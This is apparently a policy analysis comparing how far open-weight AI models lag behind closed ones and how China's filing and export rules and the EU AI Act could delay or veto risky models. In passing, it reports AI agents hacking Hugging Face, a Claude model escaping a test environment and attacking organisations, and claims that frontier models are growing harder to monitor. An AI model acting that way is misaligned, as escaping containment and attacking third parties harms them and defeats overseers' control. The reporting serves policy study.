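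On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months older.

The estimated gap depends more on the choice of tests than on the statistics. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI's longer estimate includes private tests, which developers can't train their models to do well on. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it fixed its list of tests before it knew the results. Epoch AI accepts that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month estimate may be too short.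 Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

The latest estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate for GLM-5.3, using Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

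| Estimate | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
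| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scores of earlier closed models | 93 days |

The researchers also disagree on whether the gap is closing. Epoch's average rose from three months in its October 2025 study to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since fallen to four to seven.

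A model can also complete the same task as an older one but less reliably. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July British and American testers tried Kimi K3 on it before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. An open model could therefore complete the attack about three months after a closed one first had, but a criminal relying on it would usually have failed, even though nobody was defending the simulated network.

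### How much time would refusing Heron buy?

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. Suppose instead that the imaginary model Heron was the first able to do this, that its developer wanted to launch it that day, and that its home state, A, refused permission. The developer obeys, launches nowhere and keeps the weights private.

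With Barry's lag of six to seven months, an open model as good at hacking as Heron would appear around the middle of June 2027. With Raschka's 93 days, it would appear on 4 March, and with CAISI's eight months, on 1 August.

However, the clock starts when any closed model first reaches that ability, which may be well before the refusal:

time bought = lag − time since the first closed model of equal ability

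If a rival had launched an equally capable model on 1 October, refusing Heron would gain four and a half months instead of six and a half. If the rival's model were more than seven months old, the refusal would probably gain nothing. Attackers may also be able to use the rival's model while it is on sale, so even the four and a half months are worth less than they seem.

Open models may take longer than the average lag to match an unusually large advance. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If Heron were that far ahead, and open models stayed six or seven months behind the old trend, they would take 13 or 14 months to match it. They might catch up sooner, since rivals would know that such a model was possible. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

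The delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. Suppose A's hospitals, using Heron, need four months to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit. A delay of six and a half months is enough, but one of 93 days leaves them nearly a month short. If A's refusal also stops the hospitals from using Heron, they may be no safer when the open model arrives. A could instead allow a small group of defenders to use Heron, much as OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

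They would also have to install the fixes quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

If B, a market state, refuses Heron while the developer sells it elsewhere, the delay applies only to use by B's own residents.

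### When is it worth refusing publication?

A country that refuses an open-weight model gives up the advantages of open weights. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' details to anyone, and no company can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. When the American order of June 2026 cut Europeans off from two Anthropic models, anyone who had built on published weights could keep using them.

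This matters most to poorer countries, few of which have their own frontier developer. If they can afford the computing, they can adapt an open model to local languages and run it without permission from Washington, Beijing or a foreign company. Open models also keep prices down. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot comparison while costing 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

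Open release also makes scrutiny easier and helps defenders. CAISI could publish GLM-5.2's weaknesses without asking Z.ai for access, and some of AISI's safety research needs the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

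For most models, the advantages of publishing the weights probably outweigh the case for refusal. If similar weights are already public, refusing another set prevents little harm and still denies people a cheaper or better model. The case for refusal is much stronger when a model is far better than anything already published at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon, because refusal then delays access to the dangerous capability the longest, and a mistaken release cannot be undone.

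A state that wants to stop a model's weights from being published has to act before they are uploaded. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. During that pause, China was the government best placed to stop publication because it is Z.ai's home state. The United States had less opportunity even to examine the model, since its voluntary scheme for testing models before release reportedly excludes open ones, according to The Next Web.

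## How does China's filing system work as a veto before release?

Most of the leading open-weight developers are based in China, which checks AI services before the public can use them. Since August 2023, companies have had to file generative AI services with the government. An official can keep a new chatbot off the Chinese market by not completing its filing. The system gives the government much less control over what Chinese companies do in-house, offer abroad or publish.

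### Who has to file

Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API, according to AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The Measures don't define these phrases, but in practice they cover nearly any public chatbot.

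On paper, the filing requirement is much weaker than a licence. Article 17 refers to the filing procedure in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider ten working days after launch to file. The Measures don't require a provider to wait for an answer, and they list no grounds for refusing a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, made filing a condition of launch through the way it applies the rules. *China's AI Landscape* (Qian) analyses more than 6,000 records from the government's registers and describes a review that every public-facing model has to go through before it opens.

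A company needs a full filing if it trains its own model, changes the weights of someone else's, or runs an open-weight model on its own servers. A company that only calls an already filed model through an API can instead register with the local office of the CAC, which is a lighter procedure. For example, a travel agency that connects its app to Alibaba's filed Qwen model registers, but if it downloads Qwen's weights and trains them further on its own hotel reviews, it probably needs a full filing. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, by Sabio, explains the distinction for foreign companies. Sabio's employer, AppInChina, sells help with the process, so it has some interest in making it look difficult.

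### What the reviewers test

A full filing starts at the CAC office in the province where the company is registered. The company describes the model and how it was trained, shows that it obtained the training data lawfully, and submits the results of its own safety assessment. It also gives officials accounts so they can try the product. Sabio writes that applications often stall because the product doesn't match the paperwork, for example when a filter described in the assessment doesn't work. The CAC completes the filing at national level and the service gets a number.

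The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page. This makes unfiled services easier to spot and lets users find out which model an app uses.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the technical document that set out the assessment from 2024, covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. It lists 31 risks, and the provider must write at least 2,000 test questions about them. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot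 avoid every sensitive subject.

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, also requires both kinds of refusal test, as well as checks for software weaknesses and hidden backdoors in the model. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that the word *anquan* in the Chinese title can mean either safety or security. Many of the risks concern content. The first group in the 2024 document covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overturn the socialist system.

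These pass marks make more sense for content than for dangerous abilities. If a chatbot occasionally gives a politically awkward answer, the provider can correct it, as the Measures require. But someone who wants working malware can keep rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64 per cent of the time.

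Like a safety case, the filing offers evidence about a particular service. But a safety case requires the developer to work out what could go wrong, while the Chinese government lists the risks in advance, so a danger missing from the list may go untested. Sabio's summary of the assessment mentions harmful answers and attempts to trick the model, but nothing like the simulated networks that Britain's AISI uses to test hacking.

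Qian estimates that registration usually takes two to five months from filing for a company's own model, and two to three for an app that uses an existing one. Sabio says only that a full filing can take several months and that no national time limit is guaranteed. The records fit these estimates. Registrations of new apps surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and registrations of new models surged about six months after the release.

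### What the counts show about refusals

The CAC regularly publishes the number of services that have completed the process. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). It reached 796 by the end of February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 1,245 by the end of October (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

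| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed a filing, more than in all of 2025. The process lets many services through, but the notices list only successful applications. They don't show how many were refused, and there could have been 50 refusals or 5,000 alongside the 1,245 total acceptances.

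The CAC may have few formal refusals to publish, because an official with doubts can keep asking for changes until the company gives up. The FDA's reviewers held back thalidomide in much the same way. The CAC's notices don't show closures either. Adding each period's new filings to the starting total of 748 gives exactly 1,245, the total ten months later, so either no service cancelled its filing in that time or the CAC doesn't subtract those that did.

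Local governments also have reasons to want filings to succeed. Qian found that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises the city's lead in filings. The CAC's offices review the filings and other parts of local government pay the rewards, so the payments don't prove that reviewers are lenient. But some of the growth in the table may reflect companies filing to collect subsidies.

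### Delays, withdrawals and penalties

No company appears to have announced that the CAC rejected its model. The clearest sign of the system's power is that companies have withdrawn features without waiting for a refusal. In April 2026 the CAC introduced rules for services that imitate a human personality to form a lasting emotional relationship with the user. Before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that Doubao and Qwen would switch off the custom characters users had made, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories. The CAC's notice for September and October mentions just one newly filed service of this kind.

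A foreign company can take a long time to bring an AI service to China. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. The CAC announced its filing in China 21 months later, in July 2026, as one of seven services that run on phones. Apple may have spent much of that time finding partners and adapting the product, so the gap doesn't show how long the review took.

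Under the Measures, officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. In 2026 the CAC made failure to file one of the targets of a national campaign. By July the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is nearly nine times the number of services and apps that had completed filing or registration by the end of June. The campaign also covered other offences, such as poor labelling of AI-generated content, so the figure doesn't show how many products had skipped filing, but a good deal of AI was evidently reaching the Chinese public without meeting the rules.

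### How foreign models stay out

The Measures also cover services offered to people in China from abroad. Under Article 20, if such a service doesn't comply, the CAC tells other government bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse users in China, so both the companies and the government try to prevent access to their models, though some people there still use them.

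To file, a foreign developer would need a suitable Chinese company to apply, Chinese internet licences and, usually, servers in China. It would have to document its training data in detail and adapt its filters to Chinese content rules. An app that calls an unfiled foreign model can't ordinarily use the lighter registration route. A foreign retailer that wants a chatbot for its Chinese customers would therefore find it much easier to use a filed Chinese model than its usual one.

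Sabio recommends this arrangement to most foreign companies. It lets the government veto the underlying model without shutting the foreign company out of the market. Foreign companies can also file for themselves, and Tesla is among those in the registers. As a result, the Chinese version of a product becomes a separate product.

### What a filing doesn't cover

The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could run a model for months without filing anything, even if the model were like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Qian notes that services a Chinese company offers only to foreigners are also outside the system.

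Neither the Measures nor the filing categories deal directly with publishing weights. A company that downloads an open model and offers it to the public in China has to file because it runs a service. When Z.ai paused before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, the CAC had no obvious way under the filing system to make the pause permanent.

The largest gap for a frontier regulator is that one filing covers a family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, "DeepSeek", though R1 was a considerable advance on V3. Qian concludes that new versions generally don't appear in the registers. The national standard calls for a new assessment after a major update, and providers are supposed to report changes. Yet the CAC's notice for September and October records a change to only one filed service, out of more than a thousand. Companies may be discussing updates with officials privately, but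 the published system mostly controls who may open a service rather than which model they may run a year later.

These gaps make sense if the aim is to control what people in China read and see. The earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media began with the Communist Party's concern about online content, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). An unreleased model has no audience in China, and neither does a chatbot sold only in Brazil. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the rules do little to protect the Chinese public and serve partly to signal the state's support for the industry. Zhang was judging the early years, however, and the 2026 campaign and the rules on humanlike chatbots reflect more concern for users.

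### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. One stated reason was the danger that attackers could use AI to write malicious code and get past national defences, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

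A large model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Training on "important data" would also trigger the licence requirement, and training on the more sensitive "core data" would lead to a ban. The draft also bans the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts technology for finding software vulnerabilities (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). These last two rules come much closer to covering Heron's dangers than anything in the filing system does.

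But the draft defines export narrowly, as selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, or installing an unpublished restricted model on servers overseas. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the definition leaves out access through websites, apps and APIs. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is also exempt. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that new open-source releases would get automatic licences.

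荣 applies this to particular models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. Baidu has not published ERNIE 5.0, so it would need a licence to install the model abroad. Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max would not need one. Neither would DeepSeek V4 Pro, which falls below the size limit but ranks in the top ten.

A sensible argument for exempting APIs is that a company hosting a model for foreigners keeps control of it. The treatment of new open-source releases is harder to defend on safety grounds. A company would need a licence to install a powerful model for one bank in Singapore, where a contract could limit its use, but could publish the same weights to everyone after an automatic check. Exempting weights that are already public makes sense, but licensing new ones automatically gives up the last chance to stop their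 release.

Beijing probably made this choice for commercial reasons. Chinese models have gained users abroad since R1 partly because they are cheap and open, and a slow licensing system would put that growth at risk.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies before the list is final. The state-affiliated account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration, six days after the proposal came out. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. Registration looks like a formality so far, but the 2023 filing rules also looked like one on paper. If officials start taking months over registrations, companies could face a second veto even if the text of the rules doesn't change.

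### A veto on content, safety or transfer?

Suppose a Chinese company had built Heron. It could test the model on its own network without telling the CAC. To open Heron to the Chinese public, it would have to file, and officials might take four months to check the model's answers on politics, discrimination and crime. Meanwhile, the company could sell API access to users in Berlin or Jakarta, since neither the Measures nor the export draft would prevent this. It could also publish the weights, which attackers could then use against Chinese hospitals before the chatbot was open to the Chinese public.

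| What the Chinese developer does | Filing system | Export proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model in-house in China | Not covered | Not covered |
| Opens it to the public in China | Must file before launch | Not covered |
| Serves foreigners through an app or API | Not covered | Not covered |
| Installs an unpublished, restricted model abroad | Not covered | Needs a licence |
| Publishes new weights | Not directly covered | Automatic licence |
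| Sells the technology to a foreign owner | Not covered | Needs a licence, or banned |

The filing system therefore lets the government block models from the domestic market, mainly over their content and partly to protect consumers. The export proposal would also let it block companies from transferring ownership or private copies of the strongest models. Together they still fall well short of a veto on safety, because a company could develop a very dangerous model, use it and offer it to the rest of the world without permission under either regime.

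The Chinese government can do more than these rules suggest. Reuters reported that by July 2026 officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The October draft didn't go that far, but a company with its staff and offices in China would find it hard to refuse an informal request. Beijing also ordered the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore. China's legislature included an AI law in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Such a law could require companies to get approval before using a model in-house or uploading its weights.

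## How does the EU AI Act reach models made and served elsewhere?

The EU's AI Act applies to a developer in California or Hangzhou as soon as it offers its model in the EU. But the Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model launches, so the European Commission has to find a reason to intervene afterward. In China, a chatbot cannot open to the public until officials accept its filing.

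The Commission acts for all 27 member states. It has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, according to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026. Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and help courts interpret its rules, but they can't create rules on their own. Because the Commission's authority is exclusive, France can't use the Act to refuse the imaginary model Heron. It could still act under data protection law, as Italy's Garante did against OpenAI and DeepSeek, or on national security grounds.

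### What brings a model under the Act

Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever the provider is based. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an updated copy of the law, a single start-up in Lisbon buying access to Heron's API is enough to put Heron on the market, as is a bank renting it through a cloud service.

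A developer can meet the test without dealing with Europeans. Suppose a Brazilian company buys access to Heron, builds a travel assistant on it and launches the assistant in Spain. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), Heron is on the EU market and its developer is responsible for it, unless the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU.

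The Act treats AI systems separately from the models inside them. The travel assistant is a system and Heron is its model. For systems, the Act also covers foreign companies if their system's output is used in the Union. According to Recital 22, this is meant to stop companies from circumventing the Act by sending work abroad. A Spanish bank might send loan applications to a firm on another continent, which scores them with AI and returns the results. The AI would affect Spanish borrowers even though nobody had sold or run it in Europe.

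This output rule mentions only systems, so it doesn't directly reach the developer of the underlying model. It matters most for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and some duties for those systems don't apply yet. For example, certain users of high-risk systems won't have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

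### What a foreign provider has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. Providers must also document how they built and tested the model and explain it to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk.

Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's export proposal. Providers of these models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

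A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that it will. So the Commission could learn of Heron during training, but it couldn't order the developer to wait.

The main companies have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. According to the European Commission, signatories send it a safety framework and a report on each model, and providers that haven't signed have to explain how they intend to comply. The model report serves some of the same purposes as a safety case, but nobody has to accept it before the model is launched.

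The EU requires an outside assessment before some high-risk AI systems go on sale, for example when the AI is a safety component in a product that already needs one. Lawmakers did not write a similar veto before release for frontier models.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks the paperwork, keeps it for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Open-source providers are also exempt from this requirement, unless their models pose systemic risk.

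When Berlin's data protection commissioner acted against DeepSeek in 2025, the company had no office in the EU. A representative gives the authorities a contact, but that contact may be a small law firm with no control over the model. The provider is liable for any fine for breaking the rules.

### What the Commission can do

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement.

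| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information | It must give its reasons and a deadline |
| Article 92 | Test the model through an API or other means, including source code, and appoint outside experts | The documents were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |
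| Article 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 93, the Commission can make requests of providers, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for requesting withdrawal. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a model it had never tested, though it would have trouble defending that in the EU's courts.

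Before the Commission makes a request under Article 93, it can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers on systemic risk binding. Most cases will probably end in negotiated commitments, since Italy got its concessions from OpenAI, and South Korea from DeepSeek, by negotiating.

The cap on fines is low for a large company. Heron's developer earns $20 billion a year, so its fine would be at most $600 million. If the EU supplied a fifth of that revenue, and computing for European users cost 40 per cent of the EU share, withdrawing Heron from the EU would cost the developer $2.4 billion a year. On those figures, it would be cheaper to pay the fine and keep serving European users.

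A company that defied the Commission would face more than the fine. The Commission could open another case, and European companies would hesitate to build on a model that they might lose. The fine is much heavier for small firms relative to their turnover, because the €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up that earns €10 million a year and publishes a powerful model could owe more than a year's income. The Commission would also have difficulty collecting from a company with nothing in Europe.

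Since July, the AI Office has also had exclusive power over most AI systems, such as apps, whose maker or another company in the same group built the underlying model. It can inspect premises, impose periodic penalties and withdraw these systems from the market. If a national authority asks it to act against one of them, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Epoch AI estimates that open models take about the same time to catch up with closed ones.

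### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, didn't say which companies had received them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

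In October the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about break-ins by their AI systems that summer. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had got onto the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that summarises Euronews' reporting.

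The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. A regulator with no legal powers could have asked the same questions, but the companies have more reason to answer the Commission fully because it can fine them for incomplete or misleading replies.

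On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months into its new powers, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, let alone ordered a withdrawal.

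Several campaign groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to removing models from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own reports, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. The ability to check seems more urgent, because the Commission will seldom have good grounds to ask for a withdrawal if it can't tell whether a model report is accurate.

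### Serving Europeans from American servers

Suppose Heron's developer is American and serves Europeans from a data centre in Virginia. The Act applies in full, because where the servers are doesn't affect whether the model is on the EU market. The developer needs a representative in the EU, and the Commission can test Heron and ask the developer to withdraw it.

The weak point is the delay, because European criminals can use Heron the day it launches, while the AI Office still has to read the report, ask for more documents and perhaps run its own tests. The office could have prepared during training, when it first heard of the model, but the Act limits when it can evaluate a model, and one still in development may not meet the conditions.

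The developer might instead block the EU, though some Europeans would still get in through VPNs. EU product law generally applies to sellers that direct their offers at customers in the Union. A developer that blocks European IP addresses and refuses European payment cards can argue convincingly that it doesn't do this. The argument would be much weaker if the block were a token one and the developer billed thousands of customers in Germany.

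A developer that really stays away owes nothing under the rules for models, unless it chooses to follow EU rules worldwide.

### A licence that leaves out the EU

Publishing Heron's weights on a public repository would normally put it on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, though, a licence that clearly excludes the EU, like some of Tencent's and Meta's, shifts the provider's duties to any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans. A video-editing firm in Porto that added such a model to its app would have to describe training it didn't do and summarise data it had never seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the firm would also have to assess dangers it might not have the staff to test for. It would probably be breaching the licence as well.

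The clause moves the duties from the company that could meet them to one that can't. For businesses in Europe that follow the law, it works much like a regulator's refusal, except that the developer imposed it.

It is less clear that a clause excluding the Union is enough when the developer lets anyone in Europe download the file. The developer can say that it hasn't supplied the model for use in the Union, because it has withheld permission to use it there. The Commission could answer that a developer that knows thousands of Europeans are downloading its model, and does nothing, hasn't excluded them in practice. The guidelines favour the developer on this point, because the clear exclusion they require concerns what the developer states, but they don't bind the EU's courts.

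A cautious developer would also make the repository block European IP addresses. The Commission's easiest remedy would be to insist on this.

The rule makes sense if the aim is to make someone responsible for every model in a European product. It works badly against the dangers of published weights, because a developer can avoid the duty to assess the risk of hacking by adding one sentence to the licence.

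### A model that stays inside the company

Now suppose the developer never releases Heron. Its engineers in California use the model to write software and run experiments, and a small office in Dublin uses it as well. Whether the Act applies is disputed. Pistillo bases the argument for coverage on Article 2(1), which defines whom the Act covers, and the argument against on the research exceptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

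The simplest argument for coverage is the European Commission's view that using a model in-house can count as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the Union. If Heron screens every answer that the company's public chatbot gives to Europeans, the chatbot depends on it and the Act probably applies. If Heron only helps design next year's model, the developer can reply that today's product would run without it.

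The Dublin office could also bring the company under the Act. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union", and the Act also covers organisations located in the EU that use AI systems in their work. These provisions concern systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models. But under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has placed the model on the market. An internal coding tool in Dublin might therefore bring Heron itself under the Act. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are neither essential to a product nor a threat to anyone's rights, so the answer again depends partly on what counts as essential.

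Even without the Dublin office, the output rule might apply. If Californian engineers use Heron to write a report or software that colleagues or customers then use in Europe, its output has reached the Union. Taken literally, the rule would cover almost any large company's internal AI. Recital 22 narrows it to output intended for use in the Union. The rule also covers only AI systems, so it might not trigger the Act's duties for models.

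The strongest objection rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model is on the market or in service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer can therefore describe nearly everything it does with an unreleased model as development.

That argument gets less convincing the longer the work goes on. A model that has written production software every day for six months is being used for work, even if its developer is still studying its performance. The exception in Article 2(8) also ends once a system is put into service, so it no longer covers Heron if daily use in Dublin counts as being in service.

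Article 2(6) exempts models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research. The exemption has no time limit, so a model could stay exempt indefinitely. But research is hardly the sole purpose of a general-purpose model that also answers staff emails and reviews contracts. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that does only AI research for a company that sells AI, because its work is research in the ordinary sense but also has a commercial purpose. If it does, the models that do most to speed up AI development could be the least regulated.

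Pistillo argues that the scope rule and the exceptions can complement each other. They do if the exceptions protect genuine laboratory work and the scope rule applies once a company starts relying on the model. This reading is more sensible because otherwise the word "sole" would have no effect. But someone must decide when reliance begins, and the developer has all the evidence.

The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to fit into the Act than Heron. The model mainly responsible was a research model under test. Article 2(8)'s research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory for the system's intended purpose, and OpenAI had tried to isolate its tests.

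Harm in Europe is not enough for the Act to apply either. If the agents had broken into a server in Lyon, a lawyer could argue that their commands were output used in the Union. But Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the Union, and OpenAI never intended that. French criminal law on computer intrusion would be a more obvious place to start.

The Commission may do better to set the research model aside and focus on the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe, for which both companies owe it proper risk assessment and security. A leak from a company's testing environment is evidence about its safety practices generally. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts doubted in October that the Act reaches that far. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the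 EU of the hack under the Act. The company may just have been cautious, but the notification will make it a little harder to argue that the Act does not apply to the incident.

This approach would fail against a developer that sold nothing in Europe, because there would be no other model to regulate.

### Ways of avoiding the Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* catalogues what it calls "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It sorts the tactics by how far the Act already applies to a company. A company may try to stay outside the Act, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties.

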